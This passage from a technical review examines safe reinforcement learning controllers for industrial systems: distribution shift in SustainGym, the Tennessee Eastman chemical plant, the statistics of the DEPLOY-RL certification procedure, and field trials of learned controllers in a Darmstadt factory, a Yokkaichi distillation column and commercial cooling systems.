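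Yeh and colleagues place the most drastic change between autumn 2019 and spring 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic began, but their Caltech scores suggest it came later. Spring 2020 sessions were still about half as probable under the autumn 2019 model as under their own, while summer 2021 sessions were about 14,000 times less probable under the spring 2020 model than under their own.

Despite this large change, policies trained on data from summer 2021 generally did only slightly better in that period than policies trained on data from summer 2019. This doesn't show that the older policies were robust, because most of the algorithms did no better than random charging rates, and a policy that has learned little about drivers' habits won't do much worse when those habits change. The exception was a version of PPO with a separate controller for each station and a few fixed charging rates to choose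 from.

The researchers also trained three policies for each setting and kept the one that performed best in training, so some of the small differences could be due to chance.

Yeh and colleagues tested policies with several controllers in two environments, and these policies did best after the shift in both. The researchers suspect that training prepares such controllers for change because each one trains alongside others that are also learning. Later results from MARL2Grid-TR give this idea only mixed support. On its two years of test data, several controllers did better than one at switching connections but worse at redispatching.

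### Penalties and repaired actions in SustainGym

The SustainGym paper describes penalties and, for vehicle charging, a form of action repair. It doesn't describe ending episodes early, although the SafeOR-Gym paper lists this among SustainGym's methods.

The repair replaces the requested currents with the nearest set that the cables allow. If two cars share a cable with a limit of 50 A and the policy requests 32 A for each, the simulator lowers both to 25 A. It then rounds each to a current that the station can supply, which is 24 A if the station works in steps of 8 A. Rounding can push the total back over the limit. With a limit of 44 A, both requests would drop to 22 A and then round up to 24 A, for a total of 48 A.

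Yeh and colleagues used this repair in both training and testing, and report that it eliminated penalties for overloading the network. The pandemic experiment therefore measured only profit and emissions, not whether the older policies output more dangerous actions in 2021. Recording how far the simulator had to change those actions in each period would have shown this with almost no extra work. Pan and colleagues did measure violations separately in PowerZooJax's stress tests.

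The cogeneration plant uses only penalties. Each megawatt of unmet demand lowers the reward by 1,000, while each megawatt of change in a turbine's output lowers it by 2. Violations may therefore explain most of the surprising result with wind power, but the published returns don't separate violations from fuel use.

The printed formula for the penalty on violating the turbines' operating limits also swaps the minimum and maximum. Suppose a turbine may run between 50 and 150 MW. At 100 MW the penalty should be zero, but the formula adds the distance above the minimum to the distance below the maximum, giving 100. At 160 MW, 10 MW over the limit, it gives 110. If the software does the same, most of the penalty is unrelated to violations, and a policy could lower it by choosing settings that narrow the turbine's permitted range.

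### Sudden failures and slow changes

A sudden outage tests whether a policy can recover from a rarely visited state in the few minutes before another line disconnects. A policy could run for a month under ordinary conditions without having to do this. A change in demand tests whether a policy relies on patterns in its training data, such as most drivers leaving at five o'clock. If it does, its average result gets worse, even if no single day goes badly wrong, and a test on the old data would not detect the decline. Both tests need a comparison run under the training conditions with learning switched off, because SafeOR-Gym's policies had gaps even when nothing changed.

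RL2Grid's outages are rare but familiar to the policy, because the simulator draws them from the same random process throughout training. Random draws may also miss the failure that matters most. Grid operators follow N−1 security, which requires the grid to withstand the loss of any single component. Marchesini and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks test these losses exhaustively or choose them to exploit the weaknesses of the policy under test. On the largest grid, testing the loss of every line would take 186 simulations for each moment tested, and testing every pair of lines would take 17,205.

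The changes SustainGym models happen gradually, but the benchmark compares only two points in time, so it can't show how quickly a policy gets worse or when an operator should retrain it. Yeh and colleagues planned to add intermediate degrees of change. Some of the changes are easy to prepare for. For example, an operator can train a building's controller on more than just summer weather. The pandemic is a more demanding test because data from 2019 couldn't have included it.

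Both papers list conditions that their simulators leave out. SustainGym does not simulate power cuts or communication failures in its car parks, equipment faults in its buildings, or power stations joining or leaving its electricity market. RL2Grid's simulator, Grid2Op, omits the very fast electrical disturbances that follow a fault and the detailed behaviour of protection equipment. Neither benchmark combines a sudden failure with a lasting change in demand, although a grid under unfamiliar load may have less spare capacity when a line fails.

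Designers can add these conditions because they know about them, but they can't add an event that nobody has thought of. If Yeh and colleagues had built the charging environment at the end of 2019, they would have had data from only two of the four periods they compared, summer and autumn 2019. Typical sessions from those two periods differed by a factor of about 3. The benchmark includes the much larger change during the pandemic because it was built after the pandemic had begun.

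## Deciding whether to deploy a controller: the Tennessee Eastman process

The benchmarks so far compare training methods, but a plant operator has to decide whether to let one particular policy run the plant. In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) proposed a procedure that uses simulation results to decide, with a statistical guarantee, whether to deploy the policy, reject it, or abstain and keep a conventional controller. They tested it on a papermaking simulator and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control engineers have used as a test problem since the early 1990s.

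### A disguised chemical plant

James Downs and Ernest Vogel of the Eastman company presented the Tennessee Eastman problem in 1990 and published it in 1993. Downs and Vogel wanted to give academics a problem with the difficulties that engineers meet in industry, as *Self-optimizing control of a large-scale plant* (Larsson, Hestetun and colleagues, 2001) explains. The simulator represents a real process, but the company changed some details to protect its secrets, according to *Features of Linear Models that May Compromise Model-Based, Plant-Wide Control Techniques* (Yapur, 2022). The substances have letters instead of names.

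Gases A, C, D and E react to form two liquid products, G and H, and an unwanted by-product, F. The reactions give off heat, which cooling water removes. A condenser cools the stream leaving the reactor, and a separator splits it into liquid and gas. The liquid goes to a stripper, a column that removes leftover reactants from the product, while a compressor sends the unreacted gas back to the reactor. An inert gas, B, enters with the feeds and would build up in this loop if the plant didn't vent some of the gas. Venting also wastes reactants.

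The controller adjusts 12 variables: the four feeds, the vented gas, the liquid leaving the separator and the stripper, the stripper's steam, the cooling water for the reactor and the condenser, a valve around the compressor, and the speed of the reactor's stirrer. It receives 41 measurements, but 19 of them are chemical compositions that arrive only every 6 to 15 minutes, after a delay.

Without a controller, the plant usually shuts down within about an hour. In Yapur's linear approximation of the plant, small deviations double roughly every 14 minutes. *From Real-Time Optimization Techniques to an Autopilot for Steady-State Processes* (2021) gives these normal operating limits:

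| Quantity | Normal limits |
|---|---|
| Reactor pressure | At most 2,895 kPa |
| Reactor temperature | At most 150 °C |
| Liquid in the reactor | 11.8 to 21.3 m³ |
| Liquid in the separator | 3.3 to 9.0 m³ |
| Liquid in the stripper | 3.5 to 6.6 m³ |

The same five quantities have wider shutdown limits. For example, the plant shuts down if the reactor pressure exceeds 3,000 kPa, which is only 105 kPa above the normal limit. The simulation then stops immediately.

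The plant is most profitable when it runs close to this pressure limit. Candell, Zimmerman and Stouffer (2015) note in *An Industrial Control System Cybersecurity Performance Testbed* that the reactions become more efficient as the pressure rises, and Larsson and colleagues report that operating costs are lowest at the maximum permitted pressure. The pressure limit is therefore a real test of a controller, unlike the limits in SafeOR-Gym's inventory task.

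Users can also switch on disturbances. The original simulator has 20, including sudden changes in the feeds, random variation, a slow drift in the reactions, sticking valves and several that Downs and Vogel did not explain. A popular fault-detection dataset has 21, according to *Three-layer Approach to Detect Anomalies in Industrial Environments based on Machine Learning* (2020), and *The revised Tennessee Eastman process simulator as testbed for SPC and DoE* lists 28 in a later version. The disturbances vary widely in severity. A controller can cancel a rise in the cooling water's temperature by using more water, but Larsson and colleagues left out the loss of feed A because they considered it serious enough to need emergency overrides.

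### Why the problem has lasted

The Tennessee Eastman process combines several difficulties of controlling a whole plant, such as recycled material, delayed measurements and a reactor that is unstable without control. The code is easy to obtain and runs quickly. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology connected the simulated plant to real industrial controllers and network equipment, which let them measure how security software affects production (Tang, *Key Performance Indicators for Process Control System Cybersecurity Performance Analysis*, 2017).

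The Tennessee Eastman process is mainly used today for fault detection. In *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, for example, Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on fault-free runs and tested whether it detected the disturbances. Reinartz and Enevoldsen, who present a Python version of the simulator in *pyTEP*, describe the plant as the standard test for fault detection but little used elsewhere. According to Territo, Briceno-Mena and Romagnoli (2026) in *A Plantwide Simulation Library for Control-Oriented Design*, learned controllers are mostly developed in simulators of single units, which leave out the connections between units.

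A learned controller would also have to be compared with strong conventional controllers. Lawrence Ricker stabilised the plant in 1996 with 19 simple control loops, and concluded that a much more complex form of MPC had little or no advantage over them.

### Reinforcement learning on one valve

Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher (2023) report in *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller* that earlier attempts at reinforcement learning on this plant had trouble matching conventional controllers. They replaced only the controller for the valve that sets the flow of feed A. They trained a policy on a disturbance that cuts this feed, at 65% strength, and tested it at 65% and 70%. The reward was the negative of the tracking error.

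| Controller of the valve | Reward at 65% | Reward at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional (PID) | −17.71 | −23.54 |
| Learned policy | −2.58 | −12.25 |
| PID and learned policy together | −1.85 | −6.25 |

The learned policy had a smaller error than PID at both disturbance strengths, but its error grew almost fivefold when the disturbance was slightly stronger than in training, while PID's grew by a third. At 70%, the policy could not bring the flow back to normal. PID reacted so late that it risked an emergency shutdown.

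In a harder version, the controller received all 41 measurements. PID earned a reward of −14,942, and the best combination of PID and a learned policy earned −14,274, about 4% better. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm without these additions earned −20,702. Each method was trained only once, so the 4% difference is weak evidence of an improvement. The policy also adjusted only one valve, which is far less than running the plant would require.

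### The deployability score

DEPLOY-RL doesn't train policies. It takes a finished policy, simulates it under different stress conditions and gives each run a score:

**score = 1 − (0.5 × violation rate + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × recovery time / episode length)**

The violation rate is how often the policy breaks a limit. Tail risk is the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, and recovery time is how long the policy takes to return to normal. A run fails if its score is below 0.8. For example, a run with a violation rate of 10%, a tail risk of 0.4 and a recovery time of 5% of the episode scores 0.82 and passes.

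How strict this test is depends on which outcomes the tail risk averages, and Jang and colleagues do not specify them. Suppose it averages the worst 5% of time steps, counting each step as 1 if it breaks a limit and 0 if it doesn't. A 48-hour run on the Tennessee Eastman process can then spend about an hour and a half outside the limits and still pass, if the plant recovers immediately each time. If the tail risk is instead the average violation rate in the worst 5% of similar runs, and all the runs are alike, the plant can be outside its limits for 12 hours and still pass.

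They also do not state whether the violations on this plant are of the normal limits or the shutdown limits. In the papermaking simulator, the limits apply to the product, whose weight per unit area must stay within 2% of its target and whose moisture must stay within 1.5%. An "unsafe" policy there produces paper that misses its specification, which is expensive but rarely dangerous.

### Searching for the failure boundary

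Testing every combination of stress conditions would take too many runs, and most would be uninformative because the policy clearly passes or clearly fails. DEPLOY-RL looks for the boundary between the two. After 50 initial runs, it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score under untested conditions and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then simulates the condition with the highest priority, updates the model and repeats:

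**priority = −(distance of the predicted score from 0.8) + 2 × uncertainty + γ × contract weight**

The contract weight is higher for conditions the operator expects to occur often, because an uncertain boundary matters less if the plant will rarely be near it. The weight's multiplier, γ, rises from 0.5 towards 2 during the search.

In the formula as printed, however, the third term can overwhelm the other two, because the first two quantities range up to about 1 while the contract weight can reach 5. If γ is 2, a common condition with a weight of 5, a predicted score of 1 and no remaining uncertainty has a priority of 9.8. A less common condition with a weight of 1, exactly on the boundary and with maximum uncertainty, has a priority of only 4. The search would keep testing the common condition, even though another run there would reveal nothing. The software may prevent this. The contract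 weight evidently helped in the experiments, since the rate of wrong approvals rose from 4.4% to 8.2% without it.

This model also suits the Tennessee Eastman process poorly. Jang and colleagues write that the model works for about five to ten stress variables, but their tests on this plant use 21 disturbances, plus measurement noise and sticking valves. If each disturbance is a separate variable, there are too many variables. If one variable holds the disturbance's number, the model treats neighbouring numbers as similar, although number 13 is a slow drift in the reactions and number 14 is a sticking valve.

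### The deployment contract

Before testing, the operator writes down what the policy has to withstand. This deployment contract has four parts:

- **Operating conditions.** A probability for each condition the policy may meet. In the experiments, 70% of runs have normal conditions and 30% have stress.
- **Permitted failure rate.** A policy is unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of runs drawn from these conditions.
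- **Error level.** The permitted probability of a wrong approval, here 10%.
- **Fallback.** The conventional controller that takes over if the procedure abstains.

Writing these down is useful because it makes the operator's assumptions visible, and other engineers can dispute them.

A policy that never fails under normal conditions can fail in a sixth of the stress runs and still have an overall failure rate of 5%. If the stress runs on the Tennessee Eastman process are divided equally among the 21 disturbances, such a policy could fail every run with three of them, including the loss of feed A, and still count as safe, with an overall failure rate of 4.3%. Since each run lasts two days, a policy that fails in 5% of runs fails about once every 40 days.

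### Calibration on 500 policies

The procedure next has to predict whether a policy is unsafe from the results of its boundary search. For this, Jang and colleagues used conformal risk control, a statistical method that measures a predictor's past errors and adds a safety margin to its future predictions. It has five steps:

1. Train a small neural network, the certifier, on 200 policies. It reads a summary of a policy's boundary search and outputs a risk, p, between 0 and 1.
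2. Take 500 other policies and simulate each under conditions drawn from the contract. Label a policy unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of these runs.
3. Calculate the certifier's error for each of the 500. The error is 1 − p for an unsafe policy and zero for a safe one.
4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. With 500 policies and a 10% level, the correction, q, is the 451st, because 0.9 × 501 rounds up to 451.
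5. For a new policy, deploy if p + q is at most 0.05, reject if p is above 0.05, and abstain otherwise.

Since p can't be negative, the procedure can deploy a policy only if q is at most 0.05, so at most 49 of the 500 errors may exceed 0.05. An unsafe policy's error is 0.05 or less only if the certifier assigned the policy a risk of at least 0.95. If 200 of the calibration policies are unsafe, for example, the procedure never deploys anything unless the certifier assigns at least 151 of them a risk of at least 0.95.

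The certifier therefore has to be a yes-or-no classifier. Suppose a policy fails in 20% of runs and the certifier correctly predicts 0.2. The policy is unsafe, so the forecast counts as an error of 0.8, and 50 such forecasts would block every deployment. Jang and colleagues describe p as a predicted failure rate in some places, which makes the need for a yes-or-no answer easy to overlook.

If 49 or fewer calibration policies are unsafe, at least 451 errors are zero, so q is also zero and no correction is applied, however poor the certifier is. For example, with 40 unsafe policies in 500, a certifier that gave every policy a risk of zero would approve all of them and still satisfy the guarantee, because only 8% of the policies would be both deployed and unsafe.

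### What the 10% guarantee covers

The theorem limits the probability that a policy is both deployed and unsafe to 10%. The results, however, use the false-go rate, which is the share of deployed policies that are unsafe. The two can differ greatly if the procedure deploys few policies. In each row of this table, it has assessed 1,000 policies:

| Deployed | Deployed and unsafe | Share of all 1,000 | False-go rate |
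|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 35 | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| 500 | 100 | 10% | 20% |
| 200 | 90 | 9% | 45% |
| 100 | 100 | 10% | 100% |

All four rows are consistent with the theorem, even the last, where every deployed policy is unsafe. An operator about to install an approved policy cares about the last column. The theorem sets no limit on that column, so the 4.4% in the experiments is only a measurement.

Limiting the false-go rate would require a stricter error level. If the procedure deploys half of all policies, keeping the false-go rate at 5% requires an error level of 2.5%. The correction would then be the 489th smallest of the 500 errors, and at most 11 of them could exceed 0.05.

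The guarantee is also an average over policies and calibration sets, so it could hold even if the procedure approved nearly every unsafe policy of one kind. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee for a specific kind of policy would need more calibration data or further assumptions.

### Results on the two simulators

DEPLOY-RL had an average false-go rate of 4.4% over the two simulators. The next-best method in the main comparison had a rate of 8.6%. It was a deep ensemble, a group of neural networks whose disagreement indicates uncertainty. Coverage, the share of policies that received a definite decision, was 88.6% for DEPLOY-RL and 79.8% for the ensemble.

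| Method | False-go rate | Coverage | False-go rate at 85% coverage | Runs per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% | 4.8% | 152 |
| Boundary search without contract weights | – | – | 7.2% | 185 |
| Deep ensemble | 8.6% | 79.8% | 8.2% | 320 |
| Robust MPC | 11.2% | 71.4% | 14.2% | – |

The main comparison leaves out the closest competitor, the boundary search without contract weights. When Jang and colleagues adjusted all the methods to 85% coverage, DEPLOY-RL had a false-go rate a third lower than this method's and needed 18% fewer runs. These improvements are clear, but smaller than the headline reductions of about half in both wrong approvals and runs.

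On the Tennessee Eastman process, DEPLOY-RL had a false-go rate of 5.1% and coverage of 87.2%. On the papermaking simulator, its false-go rate was 3.7% and its coverage was 89.8%. The average false-go rate therefore met the target of less than 5%, but the rate on the chemical plant was slightly above it. Jang and colleagues attribute the difference to the plant's more varied disturbances.

Coverage counts rejections as well as deployments, so a procedure that rejected every policy would have 100% coverage and no wrong approvals. Jang and colleagues don't report how many policies DEPLOY-RL deployed or how many safe ones it rejected. They also give no production or cost figures, so it's unclear whether the approved policies were worth installing instead of a conventional controller.

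Abstaining also carries risk because the fallback is a robust MPC controller, which plans for a range of possible disturbances. Robust MPC had a false-go rate of 11.2% in the same comparison. The fallback uses tighter limits and may be safer, but its failure rate is not reported separately.

The 152 runs also exclude calibration. If each of the 500 policies needs 500 runs for its label, calibration would take 250,000 runs. For the Tennessee Eastman process, that is about a month on one processor at the speed reported in the review of the revised simulator.

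### Testing the policy directly

A simpler test would also use 152 runs but would need no certifier or calibration policies. The operator draws 152 conditions at random from the contract, simulates the policy under each and approves it if at most three runs fail. A policy with a true failure rate above 5% then has at most about a 5% chance of approval. This guarantee is stronger than DEPLOY-RL's because it holds for each policy separately, wherever the policy came from.

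However, the direct test rejects many acceptable policies. It would approve a policy with a failure rate of 1% about 93% of the time, but one with a rate of 3% only a third of the time. DEPLOY-RL may do better on such borderline policies, because it concentrates its runs where they are most informative and learns from earlier policies. None of the 14 methods compared appears to be a direct test of this kind, so the experiments don't show how much DEPLOY-RL's added complexity improves on one.

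### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The theorem assumes that the new policy and the 500 calibration policies are exchangeable, as if the new one had been picked at random from the whole group. Jang and colleagues approximated this by training with 18 combinations of settings and 28 random seeds. An operator, however, would train many policies and choose the best, and they list such selection among the things that break the assumption. Selection is a serious problem on the Tennessee Eastman process because running closer to the pressure limit is more profitable. If the certifier wrongly approves a few policies because it fails to detect how close they run to the limit, these may well be the most profitable ones, and the operator would choose one of them.

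Territo and colleagues' results show how much worse a predictor can do on cases missing from its training data. They simulated a different plant, with a reactor and a distillation column, and tried to predict which of 2,016 runs would end in lasting oscillations. A classifier that used only the plant's design settings found 59 of the 82 oscillating runs when its training data included the same combinations of plant and disturbance, but only 14 when it didn't. A second classifier, which used measurements from the first 100 minutes after the disturbance, dropped only from 73 to 60. DEPLOY-RL's certifier also uses simulated behaviour, which should help, but its false-go rate still rose to between 12% and 15% when Jang and colleagues transferred it from one simulator to the other.

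The theorem also requires separate data for the boundary search, the certifier's training and the calibration, and the certifier must not change afterwards. Engineers can check these requirements, but it is much harder to check that the contract describes the plant's real operating conditions. Suppose a policy fails whenever feed A is lost and never otherwise. The policy is safe if this happens in 3% of runs, as the contract specifies, but unsafe if an ageing pump raises the rate to 6%. The calibration data would not reveal this change.

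Jang and colleagues tested how sensitive the results are to such errors. The false-go rate rose from 4.4% to 7.2% when conditions differed from the contract by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% rate to 9.2%, still about twice the original 4.4%. Recalibration also requires someone to notice that conditions have changed.

The procedure has other limitations. Jang and colleagues chose the score's three weights by judgement, and changing them by 20% moved the false-go rate by about 1.2 percentage points. Each run gets a single label, so the procedure doesn't show when during a run the policy fails. Every new type of plant needs a newly trained certifier. Successive runs in a real plant are also related, because a worn valve stays worn from one run to the next. With related runs, the false-go rate was 8.2%, and calibrating on blocks of consecutive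 data reduced it to 6.1%.

Finally, the guarantee applies only to the simulator. Jang and colleagues compared the papermaking simulator with production records, but there is no public plant to compare the Tennessee Eastman simulator with, because Eastman disguised the original process. Jang's team recommends checking the simulator against the plant and running the policy in shadow mode before deployment. In shadow mode, the policy proposes actions while the existing controller continues to run the plant.

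## From the simulator to an operating plant

*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, describes the typical steps towards full control of a plant. Developers train the policy in a simulator, test it on a small physical rig, run it in shadow mode and then give it supervised control of non-critical equipment. Few learned controllers have reached supervised control. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), the algorithms for learned cooling controllers have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments. But companies and researchers have published results from some policies that controlled real equipment for days or months.

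### A factory heating network in Darmstadt

The most direct comparison between a simulator and a plant comes from a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a policy that ran the factory's high-temperature heating network for three days. Two combined heat and power units burn gas to produce heat and electricity, a boiler produces only heat, and a storage system holds heat for later. Every three minutes, the policy chose one of three settings for each of these four components. The target supply temperature was 70 °C during production and 55 °C otherwise.

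Two safeguards limited the policy. It could not stop a heat and power unit that had run for less than three hours. If the temperature in the middle of a buffer tank left its permitted range (45 to 85 °C during production), the factory's usual rule-based controller took over until the temperature was back in range. Separate local controllers operated the pumps and valves throughout.

The researchers trained the policy in a simulator and compared it with the rule-based controller, first over 90 simulated days and then over three days in the factory.

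| | Rules, simulator | Policy, simulator | Rules, factory | Policy, factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating expense (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Reward per day | −20 | −15 | −32 | −99 |

In the simulator, the policy's operating expense was 18% lower than the rule-based controller's. In the factory, it was 4% higher, and the temperature shortfall was almost four times what the simulator had predicted. The simulator predicted the policy's efficiency well but underestimated the rule-based controller's by five percentage points, so the policy's efficiency advantage disappeared in the factory even though its own efficiency hardly changed.

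Three days is a short test, and the network started in a different state for each controller. The weather hardly affects this network, and the researchers controlled the demand for heat, but conditions may still have differed from those in the 90 simulated days. However, the rule-based controller's temperature shortfall was the same in the factory as in the simulator, so unusual conditions are unlikely to explain the policy's much larger shortfall. Simulating the same three days would help to settle this.

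The researchers had calibrated the simulator with factory data, and over a two-day check its totals were within 6% of the measured electricity and 5% of the measured gas. But several of the fitted parameters were at the edge of their permitted ranges, which suggests that they were compensating for an error in the model or the measurements. A good match on total energy is also weak evidence that the simulator accurately predicts the temperature at the top of a tank, which determines whether the supply is warm enough.

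The published metrics don't include the number of times the rule-based controller had to take over. Lademann, Clement and colleagues released results from the simulated and real experiments in *Supplementary Material* (2026), so other researchers may be able to work out the number.

### Two valves on a distillation column

In January 2022, a learned policy began to control part of a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant, then owned by JSR, now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. The policy set two valves to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Operators had set these valves by hand because the plant's automatic controllers could not handle sudden changes in the weather.

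Yokogawa (2022), the Japanese maker of the plant's control system, built a simulator from the plant's design data and trained the policy there. Engineers then checked the policy's decisions against live data and past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and asked experienced operators whether they agreed with its instructions. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a case study with interviews from the plant, adds that operators first entered the policy's valve settings by hand. Manual entry is a useful step between shadow mode and automatic control, because the policy affects the plant but a person can refuse each decision.

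The policy then controlled the valves continuously for 35 days, and the products met their specifications. The plant's existing interlocks and emergency shutdown system stayed in place. Staff had a plan in case the policy malfunctioned, and they could switch it off and return to normal control at any time. One manager received several calls from operators asking whether they could stop the policy, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

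After a maintenance shutdown, the test continued for almost a year, and the plant then formally adopted the policy. Yokogawa (2023) reports that operation remained stable while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C, and that the policy used 40% less steam than manual control. The 40% refers to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be only part of the column's total. The comparison with manual control doesn't show how the policy would compare with a newly designed conventional controller.

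The two later documents differ on how well the policy handled changes to the plant. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. According to the case study, Yokogawa revised the policy with data from the first run, and the new, more stable version took over in April 2022. Both statements can be true if the old version would still have worked, but most of the year's record then comes from the revised policy.

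None of these documents compares the simulator's predictions with the plant's results. They also don't say how often the liquid level went more than 5% above or below its target, the permitted range, although the 2023 announcement says "no problems were observed". Yokogawa sells the technology, so an independent count of violations and operator interventions would be much stronger evidence.

Yokogawa (2025) announced a later project in which several policies directly controlled a larger process, the removal of acid gas from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. Engineers again trained the policies in a simulator, introduced them in three phases and relied on the existing control system's safety functions. According to initial results, the process used 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the acid gas) and about 5% less electricity. The announcement does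 not give the test duration or the number of violations, and a detailed evaluation was still under way.

### Cooling systems without a simulator

DeepMind and Google tested a policy on real cooling systems without first training it in a simulator, because they had none that was accurate enough. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports trials with the building-systems company Trane at a university campus and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The policy controlled the machines that chill water for air conditioning. It learned from the sites' own data, and the researchers retrained it every day.

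Every five minutes, the policy chose up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. It generated up to 100,000 combinations that satisfied 59 rules about the settings. A group of neural networks then predicted each combination's energy use and its effect on 24 measurements that also had limits. The policy discarded any combination predicted to break a limit, with a wider margin where the networks disagreed. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty, but 5% of the time it tried a promising one with a less certain outcome.

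The building's control system also ran its own safety checks and could change an action before it reached the equipment. The system returned to its usual rules if the policy broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. Trane's staff then had to switch the policy back on by hand.

Each trial lasted three months, and the policy and the usual rules controlled the site on alternate days. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each changeover and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The policy used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less in the mixed-use building. Trane had tuned the usual rules before the trials, so the savings might have been larger at an ordinary installation.

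The paper's introduction says these savings were achieved "while satisfying system constraints", but the policy met the limits on measurements only most of the time, about as often as the usual rules did. Some limits were too tight for either controller, and the team relaxed them during the trial. The researchers permitted small violations, which is acceptable for a cooling system but would not be for a pressure limit on a reactor. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accordingly classes the work as two live field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

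In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also trained a controller on recorded data, then used it to control cooling in a working data centre for a total of 2,000 hours. They report that it cut the cooling system's energy use by 14 to 21% without violating any safety or operating limits.

The policies trained on plant data compared better with conventional methods than the Darmstadt policy did, but this is weak evidence that plant data is better for training than a simulator. The Yokkaichi policy learned in a simulator and also did well. The tasks and the conventional methods also differed between trials, and companies have little reason to announce failed trials.

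### Faults and people that simulators leave out

Plant measurements can be unreliable. In their trials, Luo and colleagues found missing data, sensors stuck at one value, physically impossible readings and units that did not match those in the limits. In one case, a chiller's own temperature sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The policy learned from the data that it could set the chiller to 47 °F and still get water at 45 °F. A policy trained in a simulator with perfect sensors would have set the chiller to 45 °F and wasted some energy. If the chiller's sensor had read 2 °F too low instead, that policy would have exceeded the limit by 2 °F while the chiller's sensor showed 45 °F.

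Equipment also wears out. Chillers lose capacity over months or years as scale, dirt and corrosion build up, then suddenly regain it when cleaned. *Reinforcement Learning Supervisory Control with Fuzzy-Logic Reward for Multistage Gas Compression* (Torraca Neto, Giraldo and colleagues, 2026) lists sensor noise, worn actuators and long-term ageing among the things its simulator omits. Some simulators include some wear, such as the sticking valves in the Tennessee Eastman process, but a 48-hour run cannot show the effect of a valve that gets slightly slower every month.

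The Yokkaichi operators considered switching the policy off because its actions surprised them, even though nothing had gone wrong. The Darmstadt policy never used the second heat and power unit and kept switching the storage between charging and discharging. Lademann and colleagues warn that such unfamiliar behaviour may make operators less willing to accept a policy. If operators switch a policy off, the conventional controller takes over a plant in a state it may rarely have handled. None of the benchmarks in the earlier sections tests this handover.

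People also decide what the limits are. The building managers in Luo and colleagues' trials could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write all their limits as formulas. Some of the resulting limits contradicted each other and left the policy with no permitted action. A benchmark avoids this problem because its designer supplies a complete list, but a plant's first list will probably contain mistakes.

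The last omission is error in the simulator's equations. In their survey of process engineering, Bloor and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about the numbers in a model from uncertainty about whether its equations are right. A designer can prepare a policy for the first kind by varying the heat of reaction or the feed temperature during training, but this variation doesn't help if the real reactor has a side reaction that the equations leave out.

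An experiment on a hydraulic actuator, a piston driven by oil pressure, gives an idea of how much model error can matter. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) compares two policies on the real machine, one trained on the machine and the other in a model of it, with the same training settings. The policy trained on the machine had a 12 to 14% smaller error on three of the four test signals, and the two were close on the fourth. The study's conventional controller, which has fixed settings, beat the policy trained in the model on three signals and tied with it on the fourth, so training in the model removed the benefit of using a learned policy.

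### What a record without violations can prove

Suppose a policy breaks a limit in a fraction p of episodes, and the episodes are independent. The chance that n episodes in a row have no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest violation probability that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

| Episodes without a violation | Upper bound on the violation probability |
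|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 episodes, the bound is close to 3/n, so lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many episodes. A single violation raises the bound. If PC-Gym's penalised policy broke its temperature limit in one run out of 50, as the published figure suggests, the upper bound is 9.1%. Showing that a policy with one violation has a rate below 0.1% takes about 4,740 episodes.

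The episodes must also differ, so the ten identical test runs in SafeOR-Gym's deterministic tasks count as one and the bound is 95%. Choosing among policies weakens the evidence too. If an engineer tests 20 policies, each unsafe enough to have only a 5% chance of a clean record, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a clean record. The engineer should therefore test the chosen policy again on new episodes.

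A fast simulator makes these numbers easy to reach. At the speed measured for PowerZooJax, simulating 2,995 days of grid operation would take about three seconds, whereas running a real plant for that many days would take more than eight years.

For continuous operation without violations, the equivalent upper bound is three violations over a period of the same length. If the 840 hours in Yokkaichi had no violations, the true rate could still be as high as one every 280 hours, or about 12 days. A full year without violations is compatible with a true rate of three a year. For the 2,000 hours in Zhan and colleagues' data centre, the bound is one violation every four weeks. The true rates may be far lower, but the records are too short to show it.

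The calculation also covers only the conditions the simulator generates. Suppose the simulator is accurate for 99% of a plant's operating days, and the other 1% involve faults it leaves out. After 2,995 clean episodes, the upper bound on the failure rate on ordinary days is 0.1%. But if the policy fails on every day with a fault, its overall failure rate could be as high as 1.1%. Running ten times as many episodes would lower this only to about 1.0%, because nearly all the risk would come from days the simulator cannot produce.

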